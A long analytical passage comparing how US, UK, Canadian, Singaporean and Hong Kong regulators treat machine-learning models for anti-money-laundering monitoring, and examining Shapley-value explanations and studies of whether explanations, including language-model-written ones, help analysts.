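Banks still have to test such rules, because federal law requires independent testing of a bank's anti-money-laundering programme, whatever software it uses. New York's Department of Financial Services adds requirements in its Part 504 regulation, which is binding, unlike SR 26-2. Since 2017, Part 504 has required the banks that the department licenses, including branches of foreign banks, to test their monitoring before and after they put it into use. The tests must cover the data, the logic of the detection scenarios and the output.

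The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with some independence. The agencies explain that both are new and changing quickly. The principles do apply to other machine learning, including the supervised and unsupervised models that score customers and alerts.

The guidance may cover only part of a system that a bank uses. For example, a large bank might score alerts with a conventional model and have a language model summarise each case and recommend whether to close it. The guidance would cover only the score, although an analyst in a hurry may rely more on the recommendation. An opinion article in American Banker complained that the agencies had left bankers to sort out many of the concerns about AI themselves.

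In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have done so.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) has given examiners of national banks a partial substitute since 4 November. The framework covers AI in general, which a 2026 executive order renamed "super intelligence". The OCC suggests ranking each use by the harm a failure could cause, how much authority the bank gives the software, and how closely people oversee it, with less weight on technical sophistication. By this reasoning, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

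That is a sensible way to rank monitoring tools, because a crude rule that blocks payments automatically can do more harm than a neural network whose alerts an analyst reads. It is also hard to reconcile with the April guidance, which can exclude a tool from its scope because the tool is simple.

The framework gives explanation and data more attention than the April guidance did. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists explainability as one of the factors in ranking a use and says that data governance may cover whether the data are representative. These considerations are optional for banks, and the framework creates no enforceable standards or new expectations.

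Smaller American banks may get more guidance from state regulators. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that a group of state agencies, which together supervise about 79% of American banks, has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI examinations.

### FinCEN's proposed rule

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives SARs, proposed a rule in April 2026 that would reform the anti-money-laundering programmes every bank must run. The rule would bind banks, unlike the guidance on model risk. The OCC and two other agencies published matching proposals at the same time, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. The rule was still a proposal on 26 October, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). It would take effect 12 months after the final version is issued,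 so banks are unlikely to have to comply before the end of 2027.

Under the proposal, banks would direct resources towards higher-risk customers and activities, and supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures rather than isolated or technical ones. Supervisors would presumably treat a single badly explained alert as an isolated failure and a model that missed a whole type of laundering for two years as a systemic one.

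FinCEN also wants to make banks less afraid of new technology. Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that banks would face no additional enforcement risk for experimenting responsibly with tools such as machine learning and generative AI. Another law firm, Paul Weiss, quotes a passage under which a bank can cite its effective use of AI as evidence that its programme works.

This protection addresses a real problem, because a bank that replaces its rules with a model may discover laundering that the rules missed for years and fear a penalty for those years. But its effect depends heavily on how supervisors interpret "responsibly". If they took it to include checks for confounding and unequal treatment, the protection would give banks a strong reason to carry out those checks. If they required only that a bank keep records and run the old system alongside the new one for a while, the protection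 would add little to SR 26-2.

### The American retreat from disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means applying a neutral practice that harms one group more than others without sufficient justification, even if no one intends the harm.

Suppose a monitoring model flags 3% of a bank's customers of Mexican origin and 1% of its other customers, mainly because it scores transfers to Mexico as risky. Under a disparate-impact standard, the bank would have to justify using that feature because of the gap. The gap is little evidence of disparate treatment, which depends on whether the bank used the transfers as a stand-in for origin.

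Federal agencies have abandoned the first standard over the past two years. In April 2025 an executive order directed them to stop using disparate-impact liability in all contexts. The OCC's *Fair Lending* (2025) put this into effect for national banks that July. Its examiners no longer look for disparate impact, or request or review a bank's own analysis of it, but they still look for disparate treatment. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

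The change to Regulation B may not last. Two community organisations sued over it in a federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second lawsuit. A legal commentary on Mondaq notes that disparate-impact liability also remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, and advises lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis altogether.

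The legal change has limited effect on laundering models because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B cover credit, and closing a current account is not a credit decision. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to treat discrimination in any consumer financial service as an unfair practice, which would have covered current accounts, but a federal court in Texas set this aside the following year. Customers whom a monitoring model flagged too often therefore had little federal protection against disparate impact even before 2025.

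The practical effect may be larger. OCC examiners will no longer ask a bank for a disparate-impact analysis of its monitoring model. The bank still has reason to test for proxies, because using transfers to Mexico *in order to* single out Mexicans would be disparate treatment. The two analyses overlap a good deal, because both require the bank to estimate how often it flags each group and find the features responsible. But the bank no longer has to justify an unintentional gap in flagging rates to its federal examiners.

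A US executive order of August 2025 directed regulators to act against banks that deny people services because of their political or religious beliefs. This makes donations to churches and campaign groups a sensitive input for a monitoring model. European banks also have to be careful with these payments under the AMLR's rules on special-category data, although those rules had a different political motive.

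### The United Kingdom and Canada

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the financial soundness of banks in the United Kingdom. Its supervisory statement on model risk, SS1/23, has been in effect since 17 May 2024. It applies in full to British banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, mostly large ones. Like SR 26-2, it sets out expectations rather than rules, but the PRA has not promised to refrain from criticising banks that don't meet them. The PRA also expects each bank to name a senior manager responsible for the whole model risk framework.

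The PRA defines models more broadly than the American agencies do, and includes qualitative as well as quantitative inputs and outputs. It also says that banks should consider applying the relevant parts of the framework to deterministic rules or algorithms that are not models but are complex and materially affect business decisions. A set of 200 interacting monitoring scenarios might well qualify, though a single cash threshold is unlikely to.

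The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects banks to sort their models into tiers by materiality and complexity, and to give the higher tiers more scrutiny. A bank's assessment of complexity may consider how far people can interpret and explain the model, and how easily its designers' choices or its data could introduce bias. The PRA doesn't forbid models that are hard to explain, but they may end up in a higher tier and face more demanding validation. Banks should also check that the data used to develop a model are representative of the customers the model will score and free from inappropriate bias.

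The PRA oversees banks' soundness, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees their treatment of customers and their controls against money laundering. The FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. The most important of these for bias is the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023. It requires firms to work towards good outcomes for retail customers and monitor whether some groups fare worse than others.

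The Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination in services, which is close to the disparate impact standard that the American agencies have given up. The Act includes nationality in its definition of race. If the model in the earlier example ran in London and flagged one nationality three times as often as the rest, the bank might have to show that the feature responsible was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Catching launderers is plainly a legitimate aim, so the dispute would be over whether another model could catch about as many with a smaller gap between nationalities. A bank that had never tried another model would be in a weak position.

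Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to every federally supervised bank and insurer, with no threshold like the American $30 billion one. It expressly covers AI and machine learning, and it does not exclude generative AI. A small Canadian bank that uses a language model to triage alerts will therefore have to treat it as a model under E-23, while a large American bank may follow SR 26-2 without doing so.

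OSFI expects banks to give each model a risk rating that determines how much review, approval and monitoring the model gets. The rating should reflect the size of the business that depends on the model and the model's complexity, autonomy, data reliability and effect on customers. The last factor covers losses to customers, such as the café owner's, which the American definition of model risk largely leaves out. Data should be accurate, representative and traceable to their source, and banks should consider bias and whether they can explain the results.

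E-23, however, is a guideline about the health of financial institutions. A different body, Canada's financial intelligence unit FINTRAC, examines whether banks comply with the law on money laundering. The Canadian Human Rights Act, which applies to banks, bans discrimination, including practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. A Canadian bank's duties therefore come from several sources, much like a European bank's.

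### Singapore and Hong Kong

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, has the most detailed fairness principles of these authorities, and some of the oldest. Its 2018 FEAT principles (fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency) are voluntary. Under them, a firm's use of AI should not systematically disadvantage any individual or group unless the firm can justify the decision. The firm should also be able to justify using any personal attribute as an input. A bank that wants to include nationality in its customer risk score would therefore have to justify that feature separately, even if the overall results looked fair across groups.

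On transparency, the principles provide for telling customers, on request, which data a decision used and how the data affected it. They also cover the risk that too much openness could help people manipulate a model. This risk matters more in laundering detection than in lending, because a launderer who learned which features raised an alert could change his behaviour to avoid it.

In November 2025 MAS began consulting on draft Guidelines on AI Risk Management, which would apply to all financial institutions and all AI, including generative AI and agents. Firms would have 12 months to adapt once MAS had issued the final text. They would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. The rating would determine how strictly the firm applied controls on data, fairness, explainability, human oversight, testing and monitoring.

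Assessing reliance as well as impact and complexity is useful for triage models. Two banks might run the same model on the same alerts, one to sort the analysts' queue and the other to close low-scoring alerts unread. The impact of a mistake and the complexity of the model could look similar on paper, but the second bank relies on the model far more, so the draft would require it to scrutinize the model more closely.

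The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) issued 12 high-level principles on AI in November 2019, which banks should apply in proportion to the risk of each application. They cover data quality, validation, auditability, supplier oversight, fairness and ethics. The HKMA expects banks to build in a level of explainability that suits the importance of the application, and it doesn't accept the excuse that a model is a black box. Separate guidance on consumer protection, issued the same month, covers fairness and disclosure when banks use AI in dealing with customers.

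The HKMA is also the only authority here that has written to banks specifically about using AI to monitor suspicious activity. In September 2024 it told them that it considered AI better than conventional rules at picking out the activity that matters. It expected banks to study whether they could adopt AI and to submit their plans by the end of March 2025. A bank could still conclude that AI did not suit it, but only after doing the study. The Electronic Money Association asked AMLA for much the same arrangement in Europe.

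### Principles without a supervisor behind them

In December 2022, the Wolfsberg Group published five principles for using AI and machine learning in financial crime compliance: legitimate purpose, proportionate use, sound design and technical expertise, accountability and oversight, and openness and transparency. The group's member banks wrote them for laundering detection and related work, so the principles fit the subject better than most official guidance. For example, the group calls for openness but says banks should not reveal so much that criminals can evade detection or a customer learns of a SAR.

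Proportionate use means weighing the benefits of a model against its risks, including the margin for error, and reviewing that balance regularly. The principles contain no thresholds or prescribed tests, and nobody outside a bank checks whether it follows them. They are most useful as a starting point for a bank's internal policy, or as a list of topics to raise with a supplier.

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the largest economies, added 12 sound practices on AI in 2026. It can't bind banks or its own members, so the practices will affect a monitoring model only if national supervisors adopt them. Its mandate is the stability of the financial system, so it has more reason to worry about hundreds of banks buying the same model from one supplier than about one customer who can't get an explanation.

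### Where the regimes differ most

The entries for Singapore describe the 2018 principles and the draft of November 2025.

| Regime | Status | Explanation | Bias and data | How demands grow with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: SR 26-2 | Guidance since April 2026; no criticism for non-compliance | Interpretability measures are one option in validation | Bias not mentioned; check quality and relevance of data | By the model's exposure and purpose; mainly banks above $30 billion |
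| United Kingdom: SS1/23, FCA rules and Equality Act | SS1/23 sets expectations since May 2024; the Consumer Duty and the Act bind | Poor explainability can raise a model's tier | Representative data without inappropriate bias; indirect discrimination is unlawful | By materiality and complexity |
| Canada: E-23 | Guideline, in effect from May 2027 | Banks consider whether they can explain results | Accurate, representative and traceable data; attention to bias | By a risk rating that includes effects on customers |
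| Singapore: FEAT and draft guidelines | Voluntary principles; draft guidelines | To customers on request, within limits | Justify group disadvantages and the use of personal attributes | By impact, complexity and reliance |
| Hong Kong: HKMA principles | Supervisory guidance since 2019 | Suited to the application's importance; no black-box excuse | Good-quality data; fair and ethical use | By the risk of the application |
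| Wolfsberg Group | Voluntary principles since 2022 | Open, but without helping criminals or revealing SARs | Legitimate purpose and sound design | By weighing benefits against risks |

The regimes differ much less on explanation than on bias. None of these supervisors expects a bank to follow every calculation inside a neural network, and AMLA took the same position in its June draft. They all accept that the explanation may depend on how the bank uses the model. The regimes differ more on who receives the explanation. Guidance on model risk mainly covers explanations to validators, managers and supervisors, whereas Article 76 of the AMLR entitles the customer to one.

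The United States and the United Kingdom are furthest apart on bias. A bank that runs one model in both countries may have to justify a gap in results between nationalities to a British court, while its OCC examiners are instructed not to ask about it. The bank could test the model once, to the British standard, and use the results everywhere, but American lawyers may advise against this because a written analysis that shows a gap could become evidence in a private lawsuit or a case under state law. The bank also has less reason to take that risk because no federal examiner is requesting the analysis.

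The guidance also differs in scope, which affects which tool a bank chooses. SR 26-2 covers conventional machine learning but not simple rules or language models, so a bank can stay outside it by using either of those. Canada's guideline and Singapore's draft have no such exemption for AI, and the PRA expects banks to consider including their complex rules. The American arrangement is the hardest to defend on grounds of risk, because conventional models are easier to test than language models and often more accurate than rules. The incentive to avoid conventional models is probably weak, since a bank faces no criticism for ignoring the guidance, and American examiners now ask about AI in every routine examination, according to a Reuters report that Tolomia (2026) summarises.

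## Explaining a model's alerts to analysts, validators and supervisors

An analyst who opens the café owner's alert wants to know what to look at first. The manager responsible for the model wants to know which kinds of laundering it would miss, and a validator wants to check how it works. Banks produce many of their explanations with techniques that divide the model's score among the features behind it. These techniques can help people explore a model, but they can also mislead. The most careful experiments have found that they make analysts more confident without making their decisions more accurate.

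### Who needs which explanation

The Dutch Banking Association lists the needs by role:

| Role | Purpose of the explanation | What the bank provides |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Understand why an alert arose, in order to investigate it | Detailed explanations of single alerts, a description of what the model does, work instructions |
| Risk or model owner | Show when alerts do and do not arise, overall and case by case | Explanations of single alerts and of the whole model, functional documentation, monitoring of the live model |
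| Compliance officer | Check that the model follows the bank's policy and meets its design requirements | Explanations of the whole model, functional documentation, analysis of coverage and remaining risk, monitoring |
| Developer, validator or supervisor | Understand the model technically, including its code and expected behaviour | Technical documentation, both kinds of explanation, monitoring, details of the production code |

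Customers are not in the table because their right to an explanation comes from the law, not from a role in the bank's work.

The risk owner's need is probably the hardest to meet, because it includes explaining why the model failed to raise some alerts. The Dutch Banking Association points out that when a model misses a case, the score is too low for a breakdown of that score to reflect the behaviour the model missed. Analysts therefore have to judge for themselves which kind of laundering it was.

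Banks and supervisors may also disagree about how much an explanation should cover. For *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) held 13 interviews with 21 people at three large Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. They listed ten kinds of information, from the reasons for a single outcome to the people accountable for the system, and asked which ones mattered to supervisors. For laundering models, the supervisors chose all ten. One bank chose four, leaving out both the reasons for single outcomes and the training data. The other chose nine and gave the tenth partial importance. Kuiper and colleagues conclude that supervisors want broader explanations than banks do, but in laundering detection the bank that chose four accounts for nearly all of the difference.

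In the interviews, bank staff, especially developers, tended to think of explanation as a set of technical tools for a model. The supervisors also wanted to know how the bank had designed the process around the model and who was accountable for it. One supervisor would accept any type of model for laundering detection if the bank could explain it properly, but decided case by case what counted as a proper explanation. This leaves banks free to choose a method, but they can't be sure in advance that their explanation will be good enough.

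The need for an explanation also depends on who makes the decision. For *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, Gerlings and Constantiou (2022) worked with a European bank for two years and conducted 23 interviews there. The bank used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to score alerts from some of its simpler rules, and tried two ways of using the scores.

In one trial the model closed the lowest-scoring alerts, which cut investigators' workload by about 20%. Investigators had little need to understand decisions they never saw, but auditors did, as did colleagues whose larger cases later included a closed alert. An investigator who closes an alert records why, but the model left only a number. One data scientist doubted that anyone could fully explain why it had closed some alerts and not others.

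In the other trial, the model closed no alerts, and investigators could see whether it rated an alert low, medium or high. The decision was theirs, so they needed to know what the rating meant. One said that the rating "influences me quite a bit". Gerlings and Constantiou suggest that the bank either hide the score from investigators or add an explanation in terms they use in their own work. Hiding it seems safer until the bank has a good explanation. The staff who distribute the alerts could still use the scores to send out the most urgent alerts first.

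### Whole models and single alerts

A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all customers, while a local explanation covers one score. The most common global method averages the size of each feature's contribution over many customers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, applied this method to a model at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. The model uses 280 features to look for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. Over 400 customers, the 15 most important features made up about 46% of the total contribution, so a validator who read only those 15 would miss over half of what moves the scores.

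Averages also hide rare behaviour. A feature that matters for one customer in ten thousand ranks low in a global ranking, although it may be the whole reason for that customer's alert. The Dutch Banking Association therefore advises banks not to judge such features by their share of all alerts.

People can read some models directly, without a separate explanation. In a logistic regression with ten variables, each variable has a fixed weight, and a fixed curve turns the weighted sum into a probability. At the banks that Kuiper and colleagues visited, a mortgage risk model of this kind had 10 to 15 variables, partly because capital rules make it hard to get complex models approved. These banks used their most varied and advanced models for detecting money laundering.

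The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Her argument has merit, because a readable model can be explained exactly, while an explanation added later is a simplification. But laundering often shows up only in combinations of behaviour, which a simple weighted sum can't capture unless the developer thinks of each combination beforehand. A regression with 280 overlapping features would also not be readable. It still seems reasonable to ask a bank to build a readable model first and measure how much laundering it misses.

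A bank can also make a complex model partly interpretable by forcing its score to move in only one direction as a feature rises. For example, depositing more cash would never lower the score. A validator can then rely on that relationship without following the calculation.

### How Shapley values divide a score

The usual way to explain a single score from a complex model is to calculate Shapley values. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. In a model, the members are the features, and the winnings are the amount by which they raise the score above a baseline. SHAP is the best-known set of methods for calculating Shapley values.

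Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give the formula for the contribution of feature i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. v(S) is the model's expected score when only the features in S are known. The result is the average change in the score when feature i is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the customer's features one at a time. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

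Suppose the café owner's score depends on only two features, her cash deposits and her transfers abroad. With neither known, the score is the baseline of 0.02. Her cash deposits alone would raise it to 0.30, and her foreign transfers alone to 0.10. With both, it is 0.80. There are two possible orders, each with a weight of one half:

cash = ½ × (0.30 − 0.02) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.14 + 0.35 = 0.49

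transfers = ½ × (0.10 − 0.02) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29

The two contributions add up to 0.78, the rise from 0.02 to 0.80. Shapley values always add up in this way. They are also equal for features with identical effects, and zero for a feature that never changes the score.

An analyst's screen might show this result as "cash 63%, transfers 37%", which leaves out the effect of the combination. Cash alone raises the score by 0.28 and transfers alone raise it by 0.08. The remaining 0.42, more than half of the total rise, occurs only because the customer does both, and the formula splits it equally between the two features. Cash deposits followed by transfers abroad are a familiar laundering pattern, so the combination may be the most useful thing to tell the analyst.

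With two features there are four sets to evaluate, but with 280 there are 2²⁸⁰, too many for any computer. OCBC uses TreeSHAP, which avoids this problem for models made of decision trees by using the structure of the trees. For other models, software estimates the values from a sample of the sets. An alternative method, LIME, fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case and reports the simple model's weights.

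### Turning features into families

Analysts can only understand a list of Shapley values if they understand the feature names. Most learn little from a name like "standard deviation of cash deposits", and a model may have dozens of similar features. According to the Dutch Banking Association, some banks therefore group related features into families such as "abnormal cash patterns over the last three months". In the association's sample display, 80% of the score comes from cash paid in, 15% from round amounts and 3% from cash taken out. The association also recommends linking features to specific laundering risks, which gives the analyst a suspicion to test as well as a number to look up. Banks can use the same links to estimate how well a model covers each risk.

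The simplest way to get a family's contribution is to add up its members' contributions. *groupShapley* (2021) instead treats each family as a single member in Shapley's formula, which is much quicker because five families have only 32 possible sets. The two methods agree only under certain conditions.

Suppose a score rises by 0.60 only when a customer makes many cash deposits, pays in a large total and sends money abroad. Each of the three features is credited with 0.20, so the two cash features together get 0.40 and transfers get 0.20. If the bank instead treats the cash features as one, cash and transfers get 0.30 each. Under the first method, splitting cash into more features would make it look more important even though the customer had done nothing different. Grouping related features before assigning credit avoids this, so it seems the better choice for an analyst's screen.

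How features are grouped also matters. Zhang and colleagues sort their 280 features into five groups, one of which, "transaction patterns", contains 263. That may be adequate for documentation, but an analyst would learn almost nothing from being told that transaction patterns drove an alert. The groups also overlap, so their contributions would add up to more than the score.

### Where the numbers mislead

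Shapley values depend on how the software fills in the features it treats as unknown. It usually draws them from a set of other customers, and the choice of customers can change the result greatly. In the example above, the café owner's baseline was the bank's average customer. Suppose the bank compared her with other cafés, which also pay in a lot of cash. A typical café scores 0.28. Her cash alone would raise that to 0.30, her transfers alone to 0.76, and both together to 0.80. The contribution of cash falls from 0.49 to 0.03, while that of transfers rises from 0.29 to 0.49.

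Both results are correct, but the first explains why she stands out among all customers and the second explains why she stands out among cafés. Her analyst probably wants the second explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise treats the baseline as a modelling choice made to answer a particular question. It cites an experiment with a related method in which changing the baseline could reverse the sign of most features' contributions. A bank should therefore tell analysts which group it is comparing the customer with.

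Correlated features create a different problem. The number of cash deposits and the total paid in usually rise together. Suppose they are perfectly correlated and the model uses only the total. One version of the method fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones, and it gives the total all the credit. Another version uses the correlation to infer the total from the number of deposits, so it gives each feature half the credit, even though the model never uses the number of deposits.

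The first version describes the model's calculation correctly, but it does so by running the model on implausible customers, such as one with forty deposits that add up to €10. The second version uses realistic customers but is hard to calculate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* shows that for some models the two can differ by any factor, so a Shapley value means little unless the bank states which version it used. The problem is common because most realistic datasets contain correlated features, as *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) notes. At OCBC, for example, the model compares money in with money out over 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. If the attribution were split among these four features, each might look minor even if the behaviour as a whole was important. Grouping features into families helps if the correlated features are in the same family.

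Explanations can also change between runs when the customer's data, the model and its prediction stay the same. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran sampling-based versions of SHAP on the same models and cases. For one loan applicant, two runs produced entirely different top three features. Such disagreement was widespread across four datasets on credit, income and diabetes, even for very high-confidence predictions. Explanations could look stable when measured by the average change in SHAP values, even though the top-ranked features changed places.

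TreeSHAP avoids much of this noise because it does not sample sets of features, but it does not prevent explanations from changing when the model itself changes. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining their models from different random starting points also changed the explanations, and on smaller datasets it generally changed them more than sampling did. Confirmed laundering cases are scarce, so banks should expect some of this variation. A bank that retrains every month should store each explanation with its alert, because reasons recalculated for an auditor a year later may differ from those the analyst saw.

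Feature lists are also a poor way to describe networks. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) argues that a large payment is rarely suspicious by itself, but becomes suspicious as part of a structure such as a "fan-out", in which one account sends money to many others. SHAP assigns importance to the amount and the date but can't show the structure. In that paper, different kinds of fraud often had similar SHAP values.

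Other tools pick out the payments on which a network model's prediction depends. Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, tested one called GNNExplainer on about five million synthetic transactions, in which the true laundering patterns are known. They measured overlap by dividing the number of payments in both the explanation and the true pattern by the number in either. The overlap averaged 21.4%, compared with 1.0% for methods that picked payments at random or by the model's internal "attention" weights. GNNExplainer was clearly better than these methods, but its explanations are still a rough guide. If the explanation and the pattern each contained ten payments, a 21.4% overlap would mean that they shared only three or four.

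### Whether an attribution can say why conduct is suspicious

Govind Nair, writing in INFORMS's *10 Principles for Better Transaction Monitoring* (2025), argues that machine learning models learn correlations between features and past labels rather than causes. An investigator has to explain why the conduct is suspicious, and a list of feature contributions doesn't provide the causal reasoning needed to do that. Calculating the contributions more accurately would not solve this problem. Nair adds that investigators without technical training find such lists very hard to understand.

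He proposes that each bank write down a "Theory of Financial Crime" setting out the risks it worries about, the red flags for each and the controls that address them. The bank could express this as a network of probabilities. When a model raises an alert, the theory would supply a hypothesis for the investigator to test, for example that the customer is splitting deposits to stay below a threshold. The investigator's findings would then strengthen or weaken the bank's belief in that red flag.

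Nair is right that a contribution of 0.49 for cash measures how much cash moved the model's score. It does not show that the cash is criminal, or even that cash deposits make laundering more likely. The model may have learned to score cash highly because analysts used to report customers who paid in a lot of it.

The usual reply, that an attribution only has to direct the investigation, is convincing for alerts that a person investigates properly. The analyst starts with the cash that the attribution highlights and finds out whether the café's takings account for it. If the bank files a SAR, the reasons come from her work and not from the model. This depends on analysts treating the explanation as a starting point rather than as the answer. The reply fails for alerts that a triage model closes, because nobody investigates them and the attribution is the only reason on file.

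A bank that links groups of features to laundering risks already has part of the theory that Nair's remedy requires. But a written theory can still be wrong, and investigators who look only for its red flags will tend to confirm them.

### Whether explanations improve analysts' decisions

The best evidence comes from fraud detection, where the truth is easier to establish. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, asked three professional fraud analysts to review real online purchases that a model had given intermediate scores. The analysts could approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. They worked under seven conditions, with 500 transactions in each. Two were placebos, in which the "explanation" listed either randomly chosen features or irrelevant details such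 as the seconds in the time of purchase.

| What analysts saw | Revenue lost through wrong decisions | Seconds per decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% |
| Data and model score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% |
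| Data, score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% |

The model's score made the analysts faster and more accurate. The genuine explanations included LIME and two methods for tree models, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. None significantly improved on the score alone, and as a group they slowed the analysts down. Placebo explanations did about as well as the genuine ones. Analysts still felt better informed with the genuine explanations. They were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP and 36% with LIME.

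An earlier experiment with the same analysts had found that explanations improved accuracy, but half of its transactions were fraudulent, against 15% in reality, and every mistake counted equally regardless of the purchase's value. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real rate and weighted mistakes by their cost, which makes their result more relevant to a working team. However, they tested only three analysts, who went through the conditions in a fixed order and so may have learned to ignore explanations by the time they reached the placebos.

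A larger experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues supports the main finding. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, and compared eight versions of Shapley values with no explanation. No version made decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made participants more confident. The technical measures researchers usually use to rank explanations did not predict which ones participants found clear or helpful. Several members of both teams worked for the software company Feedzai, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain these unwelcome results.

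These results may not fully apply to money laundering. The fraud analysts needed about a minute per purchase and could see all the relevant data on one screen. A laundering investigation takes longer and covers months of payments, so a hint about where to look could be more useful. The effect on confidence is still worrying because Ogbeide and colleagues found that laundering experts were already overconfident. A bank could test the effect of explanations at little cost by withholding them from a random share of alerts for a few months, then having senior staff review both groups without knowing which was which.

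### Explanations written by language models

Some banks now use a language model to turn feature contributions into sentences. At OCBC, Zhang and colleagues first showed analysts charts of SHAP values, which the analysts found slow to read. The bank now sends the ten largest feature contributions to a language model on its own servers. It instructs the model to name red flags in plain language, cite only those ten features and avoid speculation. The three analysts who use the system reported that the explanations made it easier to judge quickly whether an alert was plausible.

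In the first month, analysts confirmed 89% of alerts as money mules, compared with 61% under the old rules, while alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. These results do not show whether the explanations helped, because the bank replaced the detection method at the same time. The analysts who confirmed the alerts had also read the explanations. If persuasive explanations make people more confident, as they did in the fraud experiments, they could account for some of the confirmations.

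Before choosing a language model, the bank had evaluators rate texts that three candidates wrote about 20 alerts, without knowing which model wrote each text. The winner, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy but only 2.90 for completeness, and the weakest scored 2.55 for accuracy. The most common mistakes were overstating SHAP values, sometimes tenfold, and misreading the ratio between money in and money out. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the test could not show how the texts describe an innocent customer, which is an important gap because the models were instructed to give only reasons for suspicion.

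One published example shows how a text can be wrong even when it invents no numbers. It describes an "entity" that has existed for over 32 years and suggests that someone may be using established accounts for crime. But the most important feature in the bank's model is the number of days since the customer's birth, so the customer was quite possibly just 32 years old. The analyst confirmed the alert and may well have been right, but the text's remark about the entity's age was not a good reason to confirm it.

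*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) describes the danger of explanations that are plausible but not faithful to the model. The danger grows when a language model makes decisions as well as explaining them. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) had a language model investigate uncertain cases in synthetic payment data. It could look up the transaction, the score and its SHAP values, the accounts involved and similar past cases. On a sample with equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate cases, it was right 65.0% of the time, while the original model's score alone was right 71.7% of the time. When the two disagreed, the language model usually replaced a correct decision with a wrong one, and it gave a coherent reason every time, so a reviewer would not have noticed the errors by judging the quality of the writing.

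*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* tests a stricter design. For each alert, software retrieves a small file of evidence: the bank's policy, the customer's profile, the rule that raised the alert, the payments and similar past cases. The language model then recommends whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate the alert. It must cite an item in the file for its claims and list evidence both for and against its conclusion. A separate program checks that the cited items exist and that amounts and dates match, and sends faulty answers back for correction.

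The system then runs counterfactual checks. It changes one fact, such as by removing a payment to a high-risk counterparty, and checks whether the recommendation and its reasons change accordingly. It also removes a key piece of evidence to see whether the language model stops relying on it. If the recommendation stays the same without the facts behind its stated reason, that reason probably didn't affect the recommendation.

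The researchers used public synthetic data, mainly a set of 20,000 alerts that imitates the records of a Danish bank. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall for the alerts that should be escalated.

| Measure | Language model alone | With retrieved evidence | With evidence and counterfactual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Citations that exist | 62% | 96% | 98% |
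| Sentences that the cited evidence supports | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Appropriate change when key evidence is removed | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Wrong amounts, dates or thresholds | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Invented policy | 14% | 5% | 2% |

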